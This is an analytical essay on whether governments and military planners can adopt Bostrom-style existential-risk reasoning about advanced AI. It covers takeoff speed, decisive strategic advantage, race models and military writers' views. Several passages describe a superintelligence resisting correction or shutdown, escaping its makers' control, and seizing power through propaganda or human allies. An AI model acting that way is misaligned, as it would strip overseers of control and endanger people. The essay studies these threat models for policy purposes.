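# Whether governments and security planners can adopt existential-risk reasoning about advanced AI

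## Existential risk and national security as ways of reasoning

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Some philosophers and researchers hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and that governments should give even a small chance of it heavy weight in their decisions. Much of the responsibility for acting on that claim would fall to intelligence agencies, defence ministries and military planners, whose job is to anticipate grave dangers and prepare for them. These institutions developed their ways of reasoning mostly in response to hostile states and terrorist groups, and it is an open question whether they can adopt the argument about AI without changing it.

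The argument comes mainly from two overlapping communities. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many have concluded that reducing existential risk is among the best uses of both. AI safety researchers, who work at universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies, study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. Many of them have no interest in the philosophy behind the argument. Both communities took much of their vocabulary from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for many years.

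### What makes a risk existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by scope (one person, a local group, or all of humankind) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A risk is existential when it is both global and terminal, so that the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent, so Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, however horrible it would be. Such a war would be a global catastrophe, meaning a disaster that kills millions of people worldwide but from which humanity could eventually recover.

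The same paper considers a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which is not an existential risk on Bostrom's definition, though it might be terminal for the cities attacked. Officials in Delhi or Islamabad would be unlikely to describe it that way, because security officials usually use "existential threat" to mean a threat to the survival of their state. A state can be destroyed without closing off humanity's future, and a risk to all of humanity may not be directed at any particular state.

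*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) keeps the core of the earlier definition and spells out what it covers besides extinction. Humanity might survive but never reach technological maturity, or might reach it in a way that irreversibly squanders nearly everything of value. A stable world regime that permanently blocked further progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, so freezing technology is not a safe way to avoid one. Deciding which futures count as squandered requires a value judgment, as Bostrom acknowledges, and intelligence analysts do not normally have to make such judgments.

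### The argument about AI

Bostrom's 2002 paper covered the risk from AI in one short paragraph. It roughly ranked the ways humanity could end suddenly and placed AI fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might unknowingly be living in. In its example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The full argument has five steps.

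1. Superintelligence is feasible. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people expect it to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches human ability across nearly all such tasks.
2. Its goals may be misaligned. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. It requires no malice on anyone's part. The calculator does what someone asked.
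3. It could escape correction. A system far more capable than its overseers might foresee and block their attempts to change it or switch it off. The result would be loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it.
4. The loss would be permanent. People would be dead, or would have no way back to deciding their own future, and nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.
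5. Even a small probability of this outcome should therefore weigh heavily in decisions.

The first four steps are claims about the world, and the probability that all four are true is found by multiplying the probability of each, given that the earlier ones are true. If each probability is 50 per cent, the result is about 6 per cent, but if each is 10 per cent, the result is one in ten thousand. Much of the disagreement over AI risk is about these probabilities.

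Step 5 is a claim about how to decide, and it rests on expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. To show how large the loss is, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone also removes all the history that would have followed.

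Bostrom then puts a figure on that history. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time. With lives of about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives, or ten million billion. Now suppose some policy lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8:

10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

The policy is worth a hundred million lives in expectation, though it almost certainly changes nothing.

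This result depends on two assumptions that Bostrom states openly: that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, and that it counts even if it would otherwise never begin. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same tiny reduction in risk is worth 80 lives, and a defence ministry could put its money to better use elsewhere.

But the argument doesn't depend on counting future people. Reducing the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people already alive, or 700,000 in a country of 70 million. Step 5 therefore covers two easily confused arguments, a modest one that a government could accept and an astronomical one that it could still reject. The modest version needs only ordinary concern for living people and a probability that is not tiny. The astronomical version also works for minute probabilities, but only if future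 people count as much as living ones, and Bostrom concedes in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of ethics.

### How security planners ordinarily reason

The arithmetic would be familiar to an emergency planner. *Definitions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, determined by its likelihood and its consequences. Planners are distinctive in how they arrive at the likelihood.

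When security planners assess the risk of deliberate attacks, they look for an adversary with both capability and intent. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon, DHS (2010), defines capability as the ability to attack by a particular method, and intent as the desire to attack a certain kind of target. An adversary with intent but no capability is not yet a threat. *Threat Levels*, from Britain's domestic intelligence agency MI5, takes a similar approach, listing four factors behind the official terrorism threat level: available intelligence, the terrorists' capability, their intentions, and the timescale. The model is still in use, and CNA (2025), an American research organisation, advises people who manage the consequences of attacks to begin with which actors have the intent and ability to harm the United States.

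The analyst can then multiply the probabilities. In an example from DHS, the chance that someone attempts an attack is 5 per cent, the chance that the guards fail to stop it is 10 per cent, and the chance that the security equipment also fails is 30 per cent. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.15 per cent. The AI argument has much the same structure, a chain of conditions that must all hold, but in the DHS case a planner can test the guards and equipment and watch the adversary.

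The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the Pentagon's budget process describes an annual contest for money in which each military service and defence agency recommends what it needs over five years, sets priorities, and explains the risks of underfunding a programme. The declared aim is the best mix of forces "attainable within fiscal constraints". According to a companion *Defense Primer* (2025), the resulting plan covers five years for funding and manpower and eight for the structure of the forces. The Congressional Budget Office's *Long-Term Implications of the 2025 Future Years Defense Program* projects the cost of the Pentagon's existing plans as far as 2039, but does not try to identify new dangers. Even with a proposed 2025 budget of $850 billion, work on a new danger gets funded only if it wins out over other claims, most of which are backed by a service that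 knows exactly what it wants to buy.

### Where the two part company

| Point of comparison | Existential-risk reasoning | Ordinary security planning |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Humanity | One state and its interests |
| Who or what threatens | Any cause, including a mistake with no enemy behind it | Typically an adversary with capability and intent |
| Period | Centuries or more | Mostly two to eight years |
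| Uncertainty | Best available judgment, multiplied by the stakes | Intelligence, past frequency and expert judgment, often sorted into bands |
| Future generations | Count in full, in the astronomical version | Seldom enter the sum |

The two ways of reasoning partly overlap. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a secret assessment, covers risks that may directly affect "the UK and its interests", as human extinction would. A planner who cares only about one country therefore has a reason to prevent extinction, though a weaker one than a planner who cares about everyone, because most of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

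National planners also consider dangers other than enemies. An earlier Cabinet Office edition of the register listed 89 risks, including accidents, system failures and diseases as well as terrorism and hostile states. But the DHS lexicon has no entry for a danger that begins as an accident and then acts as an opponent, as a misaligned superintelligence would. Its category of accidental hazards, which arise from negligence, error or unintended failure, seems to fit how the danger would begin. Unlike a flood, however, a system that resists correction might adapt to countermeasures. DHS has a category for dangers that adapt in this way, but reserves it for threats that humans cause on purpose.

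Security planners also feel a pull back towards a familiar kind of enemy, the rival state. Bostrom later coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. Officials who expect superintelligence to confer such a lead will naturally watch the rival state building it, and may give less thought to the dangers of the machine itself.

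Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British government departments judge how likely a malicious risk is over two years and a non-malicious one over five. An older version, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, included a risk only if it could credibly occur within two years. How much these limits matter depends on when one expects superintelligence, since the five-year window covers a danger four years away but not one forty years away.

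The two ways of thinking differ more sharply in how they handle uncertainty. Bostrom argues that a danger with no track record still needs a probability estimate, and that a reassuring analysis needs a second estimate for the chance that the analysis is wrong. If experts put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand analyses of that kind contains a serious error, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. British planners instead take the worst plausible scenario for each risk, after discounting highly unlikely variations, and place it on a grid. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, the lowest likelihood band is anything under 0.2 per cent, and the highest impact score is 5, "catastrophic". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) already gives a pandemic that impact score, with a likelihood of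 5 to 25 per cent.

Human extinction could score no higher than the pandemic, which is already at the top of the scale, and chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion would both fall in the bottom band. The grid therefore omits the magnitudes that the astronomical version depends on. The modest version fits better, because a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years would sit beside the pandemic. American intelligence analysts also use probability bands, labelled from "remote" to "almost certain". DHS accepts that past frequencies cannot give a precise probability for something new or rare, such as a catastrophic terrorist attack, and allows subjective probabilities, which express a degree of belief. Security planners therefore already use judgment without a track record, even if they have rarely had to rely on it for stakes like these.

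The remaining issue is how much weight to give future generations. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, asks how much governments and others should do to lower the chance of extinction compared with the other good things they could do. He finds that the answer depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future at all. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis often settles the question implicitly by discounting, which counts later benefits for less. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today. Bostrom points out that the Stern Review, the British Treasury's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction every year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. The Review used this figure to help set its discount rate, so a large existential risk became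 a reason to give the future less weight.

### Three senses of "can"

Whether security planners "can" adopt the argument about AI may mean three different things.

The question may be whether these institutions have the methods to assess a danger that is new, uncertain and without a clear adversary. They already have some methods for this. DHS describes break-even analysis, in which the analyst calculates how likely an attack would have to be for a protective measure to pay for itself, rather than estimating how likely the attack is. Its lexicon also covers the study of alternative futures, including unlikely events with a high impact.

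The question may be whether officials and states have an incentive to use those tools. Bostrom describes safety from existential risk as a global public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from its benefits. Such goods tend to be undersupplied because whoever provides them receives only a small share of the benefit. Future people would gain most but cannot help provide them. Incentives can also be strong but misdirected. Securitization, the political process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat justifying exceptional measures, can bring an agency money and powers whether or not it makes anyone safer.

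The question may also be whether planners would be justified in adopting existential-risk reasoning, even if they have the methods and incentives to do so. In 2013 Bostrom warned that preventing a disaster that allows no second try demands foresight that few institutions can sustain. Poor attempts at it, he cautioned, could make the world less safe if speculative dangers were used to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or the loss of civil liberties. But in 2002 he had written that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse a failure to act against a major existential risk, which a defence ministry could read as permission to violate another state's sovereignty.

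## What Bostrom's chapters on strategy argue

How a state could justify acting on a superintelligence project, at home or abroad, depends on how the project would unfold and how much power it would bring. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives an account of this that later writers on AI and national security have built on and attacked. Most of the book concerns what a superintelligent machine would want and how its makers might control it. Four of its fifteen chapters deal more directly with strategy, covering how fast the change would come, whether the leader would dominate everyone else, what would happen if several powers reached superintelligence together, and what governments should do beforehand. Bostrom warns in the preface that many of his points "are probably wrong", though some of the people who repeat them have been less cautious.

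### How a small lead could become dominance

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the interval between the first machine with roughly human-level general intelligence and a machine that far exceeds humanity's combined intellectual capacity. This interval could be short even if the first machine is a long way off, and its length determines what governments can do.

Bostrom argues that in a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, governments can try out policies one after another, train experts, and negotiate enforceable treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which is too short to build new institutions but long enough to use existing ones. A fast takeoff is over in minutes, hours or days. Nobody may notice it until it is too late, and at best a leader could take a simple step planned in advance, like opening the nuclear briefcase.

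To judge which is likeliest, he uses a schematic equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first, human researchers supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. The system's ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster still if recalcitrance falls as the system improves.

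In one illustration, human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and capability rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. The formula gives infinite capability at 18 months, so physical limits would have to slow the process before then.

Suppose two projects follow this path six months apart. Under the same formula, the leader is about 26 per cent more capable before the crossover. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold after its crossover, its rival has improved less than fourfold. A rival one month behind would by then be about forty times less capable than the leader.

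All of this depends on the shape of a curve that Bostrom chose for illustration and that nobody had measured. He concedes that a change this large and fast has no precedent, yet he considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. One of his reasons is that plenty of spare computing power may be available when the right software arrives. Another is out of date, because he imagined a machine that reached human level and then improved rapidly by reading the Internet, whereas today's developers train their models on much of the Internet from the start.

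### What past races suggest

A lead matters only if it is long compared with the takeoff, so Bostrom looks at how long leads lasted in six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The runner-up arrived 49 months after the leader with the fission bomb, 36 months with the fusion bomb, and 60 months with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The gap was about four months for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month for putting a person in space.

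Bostrom infers that leads of a few months to a few years are typical. Two projects are therefore very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, while several would probably go through a slow one concurrently. A moderate takeoff could go either way, and the runner-up may still lose even if the takeoffs overlap. In his example, the leader starts six months ahead, and a takeoff needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. He compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the summit.

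Six cases from a single rivalry are thin evidence, and Bostrom acknowledges in his notes that the gaps depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. The cases are also odd evidence that a lead brings dominance, since the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not gain control of the world. History supports the claim that someone is likely to lead by months or years, but the claim that such a lead could be enough for dominance comes from Bostrom's account of takeoff.

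### Whether governments would notice and step in

Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to takeoff. A powerful state might also acquire a foreign project by espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest. If it could not acquire the project, it might destroy it. The later proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) centres on this possibility, with states deterring each other by threatening sabotage.

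These scenarios assume that governments see superintelligence coming. In 2014 Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard, presumably because hardly anyone expected it soon. He predicted that they would look harder once prestigious scientists believed there was a substantial chance of it. He thought that watching the few best-funded projects would be manageable, but that stopping all work everywhere would be much harder because AI research needed only a personal computer. Developers of the most capable models now need very large data centres, so the leading projects are easier to find than he expected, although a picture of a data centre does not show what the software inside can do.

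He also gives reasons why agencies might fail. Bureaucracies can be too rigid to grasp a development that outsiders understand. Political or religious controversy, or association with charlatans, might make the subject taboo, and companies might lobby to protect a profitable business. Even a correct warning might not convince political leaders. The physicist Leó Szilárd had to persuade a colleague to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt remained sceptical of the project after it had reached full scale.

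Bostrom's advice in this chapter is for activists. He suggests that those who want the greatest expected effect may wish to plan mainly for cases in which states stay fairly oblivious to advanced AI, even if other cases are more probable, because private individuals have more influence when states are oblivious. This may be why the chapter has so little advice for officials whose governments are already paying attention to advanced AI.

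### From advantage to singleton

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage may or may not use it to suppress all competitors. If it does, the result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

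His main comparison is with the United States after 1945, which "may have had, or been in a position to achieve" a decisive military advantage. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Russell seems to have wanted to use the threat to make the Soviet Union accept international control of nuclear technology. Von Neumann reportedly favoured bombing straight away, though Bostrom allows that he may have said so to impress anti-communist hawks.

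The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, was a peaceful route to a similar end. The Americans would give up their monopoly on nuclear weapons, and an international agency under the United Nations would control nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block action against its own violations. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, so he refused, and a nuclear arms race followed.

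Bostrom lists several things that restrain human organisations in such a position. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. Leaders may accept moral limits, or shrink from an irreversible act whose results they cannot foresee. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 people in a group of 100 can seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 can then do the same to the other 25. And conquering the world by nuclear war would have caused almost unthinkable harm. He argues that an AI might lack most of these inhibitions, and that a state with a large enough technological lead could conquer the world with far less harm. If it could disarm every other country without killing anyone, a first strike would be much more tempting.

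One participant in Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, challenged the nuclear comparison, doubting that a few atomic bombs would have settled anything. The participant reasoned that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing some cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. Bostrom's wording allows for this doubt. But if being the only nuclear power for several years did not give a country a decisive advantage, the standard is very high, and a planner cannot assume that the next powerful weapon will meet it.

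Some later writers dropped Bostrom's hedging. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, says superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Although it discusses whether the winners would avoid destroying themselves, it presents the race as one between the free world and China. Bostrom was writing about any project that got ahead, including one whose AI had escaped its makers' control.

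### The premises and the objections to them

The argument for a decisive advantage and what follows from it has five premises:

1. One project reaches human-level AI months or more before its nearest rival.
2. Its system then improves so quickly that the lead grows.
3. Rivals cannot close the gap by copying, stealing or joining forces.
4. Superior intelligence turns into power over the physical world before anyone can respond.
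5. Whoever or whatever holds the advantage uses it to stop all rivals for good.

The argument that one project could gain a decisive advantage depends mostly on how fast AI capability changes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in Grace's reading group, agreed that a very fast change could bring such an advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant had argued that a project need not outproduce the world if it could overpower the part that mattered, such as the main armies. Christiano replied that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to steal everyone else's. Budgets have since grown,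 and a project spending $100 billion would need only a tenfold gain in productivity to match the one in Christiano's example.

Grace added that the leader can pull away through self-improvement only if it reaches the crossover well before the others. Before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leading system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace.

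Even then it may have rivals close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes this objection before arguing against it. The objection is that sudden jumps in technology are rare, so growth should be continuous and spread through trade and theft, while weaker powers form coalitions against the leader. The usual example is the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo acknowledges that it concentrated power in a few nations, but that there were always at least a few, and they kept each other in check.

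The objection is right that a leader is unlikely to get there by sudden leaps, but leaps are not necessary. In Bostrom's illustration, growth is perfectly smooth and a six-month lead still becomes enormous. Coalitions are also harder to form than the objection implies. The second to tenth most powerful states could probably outmatch the strongest one today, but they have not joined forces. They would have a stronger reason to if they came to expect permanent subjection in time to act.

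The fourth premise is probably the hardest for a military planner to accept. A machine might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but somebody has to test it, build the factories, produce it in quantity and train people to use it. For such reasons, new technologies usually spread slowly through armed forces and economies. Bostrom accepts that growth that depends on physical construction takes longer than growth in software, and that even a superintelligence needs laboratories where modelling cannot replace experiments. But he expects a superintelligence to shorten these delays radically, and he describes a route that needs few factories, in which very effective propaganda persuades other nations to disarm voluntarily. His reply works only if planning and persuasion can largely make up for missing equipment and experience, which the objector doubts.

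Members of the reading group cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a historical case, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others answered that the Spaniards had help from disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI might also win by working through one human faction against another. The example still applies in that case, but the threat now resembles one that security services already know how to look for, a local faction with a powerful foreign patron.

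In late 2026 the visible leads are short. The top American companies are close enough that a single release can change which one is ahead, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are some months behind. The true gaps are harder to see because companies hold back stronger models. Leads of this size are near the bottom of Bostrom's historical range. They could be decisive if a takeoff lasted weeks, but would matter little if it lasted decades. AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI, which makes the second premise less speculative than it was in 2014, though this is not yet evidence that any laboratory has passed the crossover. The third premise looks weaker, because rivals that stay this close must be copying or rediscovering most of what the leader knows.

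### If several powers arrive together

Bostrom thinks a singleton could still form later if no project dominates at first. A second breakthrough might give one power the chance to form one. With machines doing research thousands of times faster than people, a lead of a few days could be decisive, unless espionage had sped up just as much.

AI could also increase the power of states by ending their long dependence on officials and soldiers who may disobey. Bostrom quotes Carl Shulman, a researcher who imagined a government staffing its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one loyal digital mind. Such a state could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian regime.

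A singleton might also come about by treaty, because rival powers could gain a great deal by avoiding wars and arms races. Each would have to check that the others were keeping their promises, which would be difficult because inspectors might steal secrets and software work leaves little physical trace. The parties would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. If a treaty covers the vital security of great powers, the body that enforces it must be able to overpower any of them, which in effect makes it a singleton. Stalin turned down a much weaker version of that arrangement in 1946.

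### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

The chapter "The strategic picture" discusses what governments should do in the meantime. Its central principle is differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that reduce it.

A common reply is that holding back is futile because someone will develop any feasible technology sooner or later. Bostrom answers that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it, and in what circumstances. He also notes that scientists rarely use the futility argument against an increase in their funding. National self-interest may explain the double standard. A technology might bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the world. A country that expects others to develop it can expect the harm whatever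 it does, so it may as well take the benefit.

Whether delay helps depends on the kind of risk. A state risk, in Bostrom's terms, builds up for as long as a condition lasts, such as having nuclear-armed rivals and no authority above them. A step risk comes with a particular transition, and hurrying may not reduce it, just as running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. He suggests that creating superintelligence could be a step risk. Since he judged other existential risks to be fairly low for the time being, a ten-year delay would add little risk and could allow much better preparation. The case for delay is weaker if it would let another dangerous technology, such as advanced nanotechnology, arrive first, because superintelligence could help control that technology.

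The answer also depends on whose interests count. In a note, Bostrom assumes that 1 per cent of the population dies each year and that superintelligence brings a 20 per cent risk of extinction. If only existing people matter, developing it a year earlier might be worth raising that risk to 21 per cent, because those who survived could live enormously long lives. The modest argument for reducing existential risk, which counts only the living, can therefore support developing superintelligence sooner. Bostrom points out that most voters might still prefer to wait, since most people's own chance of dying in the next year is well below 1 per cent.

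### A model of the race

Fear of rivals makes delay harder. Bostrom defines a race dynamic as a situation in which one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the competitor is imaginary. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany was close. Bostrom's notes also cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who reported a consensus among cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, that the US government would let AI research continue even if it might end in disaster. They reasoned that holding back could give a rival the decisive lead. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is relevant because it comes from the military profession.

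Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the problem into a mathematical model with four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
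- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the others' choices.

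For example, suppose five teams have maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. They are all in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each has a one-in-five chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is ε/2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, which is *s*, so the team gains ε*s*/2. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in five that it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/5. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/5. The winner therefore takes 40 per cent of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With only two teams, the same calculation gives *s* = 1 and no risk of disaster.

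With μ still at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them makes the danger worse here, as one would expect. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can also make it worse. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

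Bostrom presents the findings on the number of teams and on information as if they always held, but Armstrong and colleagues report exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra competitors can reduce the risk, because a weak team that has skimped on safety is less likely to win. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. When μ and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for all teams to know one another's capability than for each to know only its own.

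The result on information is awkward for intelligence agencies, whose job includes finding out how far rivals have got. But the model covers only information about capability. Inspectors who checked whether a rival was taking precautions might calm a race. The model also leaves out sabotage, war and alliances, and assumes every team understands the danger. A government that did not believe in misalignment would see less danger in skipping precautions, and would presumably skip more.

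### Cooperation and openness

Bostrom argues that collaboration reduces haste, leaves more room for safety work, and makes violent conflict less likely. He also appeals to self-interest. Superintelligence could open up more than one galaxy's worth of resources for every person alive, so almost anyone should prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of owning everything. He admits an important exception for people who care about rank, since they cannot all come first, however much there is to share. Defence ministries care a great deal about rank because a state's safety depends partly on its power relative to its rivals.

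Bostrom proposes an early public commitment to develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. States could agree, for example, that if one country's economy exceeded 90 per cent of the world total, it would share the excess equally with everyone. Such promises are easiest to make before anyone knows who will win. A joint international project would be harder, because its scientists might have to work in isolation from the rest of the world, and he thought the necessary level of security might be almost impossible to achieve at the time.

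Bostrom's examples show that cooperation depends heavily on trust. During the Second World War, the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also an ally. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share milking technology.

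Publishing research is a looser form of cooperation, and it can work against safety. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. In the longer term, openness about safety techniques and goals still looks beneficial, but sharing code and scientific results could shrink the leader's advantage and leave it less time for precautions that slow it down. Such sharing could also make a monopoly less likely. States therefore have to decide whether they fear an accident in a close race more than domination by the winner of a lopsided one.

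Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, identify what would make government policy on superintelligence different from policy in other fields. They argue that certain considerations therefore deserve extra weight in long-term decisions.

### What a planner can use

A planner can use parts of this work without accepting that a singleton is likely. The speed of takeoff is a good variable for scenarios because it changes what a plan must contain. If the critical period lasts months, the plan has to rely on agencies and legal powers that already exist. If it lasts hours, someone must be authorized in advance to act, which is dangerous if the warning is false. Analysts could also track the gap between the leading project and the next one, and how large each project's leaders believe it is, since a mistaken belief can start a race.

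Bostrom says little about alliances beyond the wartime examples. He does not work out what Japan or Poland should do if an American company seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, or whether the leading state's allies would feel protected or join others in restraining it. He also mostly treats governments as single actors, except in the passage on intelligence failure. In practice, nationalising a laboratory would raise questions about which department would run it, whether its researchers would stay, and how to fund it from a budget planned years earlier.

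The chapters contain almost no military doctrine. In the scenario of bloodless disarmament, Bostrom stipulates that one state can disarm all the others at the press of a button. A military staff would have to explain how the attack would reach nuclear submarines at sea, who would order it, and how to prevent a rival that suspected an attack from firing first.

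## The view that security institutions can plan for this risk

Some military and defence writers argue that AI beyond human control is the kind of danger that armed forces and security agencies already plan for, even if it calls for new methods. They argue that such a disaster is plausible, and grave enough that any government should want a plan for it. They make little use of Bostrom's calculations about future generations.

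### What military writers ask their profession to accept

In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Eshelman and Derrick (2015) argued that a machine can do harm without malice. They observed that US Cyber Command had orders to defend military networks against any attacker, but seemed to concentrate on human hackers, states and terrorist groups. Their main request was a small one, for a Defense Department working group to follow AI research and report to officials.

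Patrick Sullivan, an Army lieutenant colonel then studying at the US Army War College, went much further in an essay for the college's online journal, War Room. War Room's *Index of Articles and Features* (2017) dates the essay's release to 3 May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, though the essay's web page has shown a date in August 2026.

Sullivan asks officers to accept five premises: that superintelligent AI is realistic, that nobody will be able to keep it within limits, that it will probably come from a private company, that the company's interests will differ from those of the United States, and that the AI will threaten the existence of humanity as well as the nation. If the last premise is true, the two meanings of "existential threat" coincide.

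The premises about private companies have held up best, since companies do lead the field. Sullivan defends the claim that superintelligence is realistic mainly by pointing to the harm that could follow from wrongly assuming it will never arrive. That reasoning would justify preparing for any imaginable disaster, so it needs some evidence of how likely the disaster is. He cites a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, whose participants ranked superintelligent AI above nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction. He admits the survey was informal and nobody can know the true probabilities.

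The premise that nobody can limit superintelligence is the weakest. Sullivan defines its arrival as an unintended event, which builds the premise into the definition. He also tells planners to assume that it will get past any barrier. Military planners normally separate an enemy's most likely course of action from its most dangerous one, and can leave the worst case to a contingency plan. Sullivan says that here the two are the same. But he recommends a strategy that includes "effective hedges" against a hostile AI. It is hard to see what a hedge would do if no barrier can hold, so his advice makes sense only if the premise is too strong.

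Sullivan left the existential threat out of a longer paper from the same year of study, which appeared in *The Army War College Review* (2018). He analysed AI under the four themes of the 2015 US National Security Strategy: defence, international order, values and prosperity. He excluded superintelligence, assumed that any harm from general AI would be manageable, and concentrated on autonomous weapons and the growing power of companies such as Google. One author's choice of scope is slight evidence, but it suggests that an officer working within an official framework can easily leave out the existential question.

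In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), Zweibelson, a retired Army infantry officer, argues that AGI could change its own purpose and turn on its operators without their noticing, unlike a nuclear weapon, which does only what people built it to do. He therefore wants officers to question the doctrine that the tools of war change while its nature stays the same.

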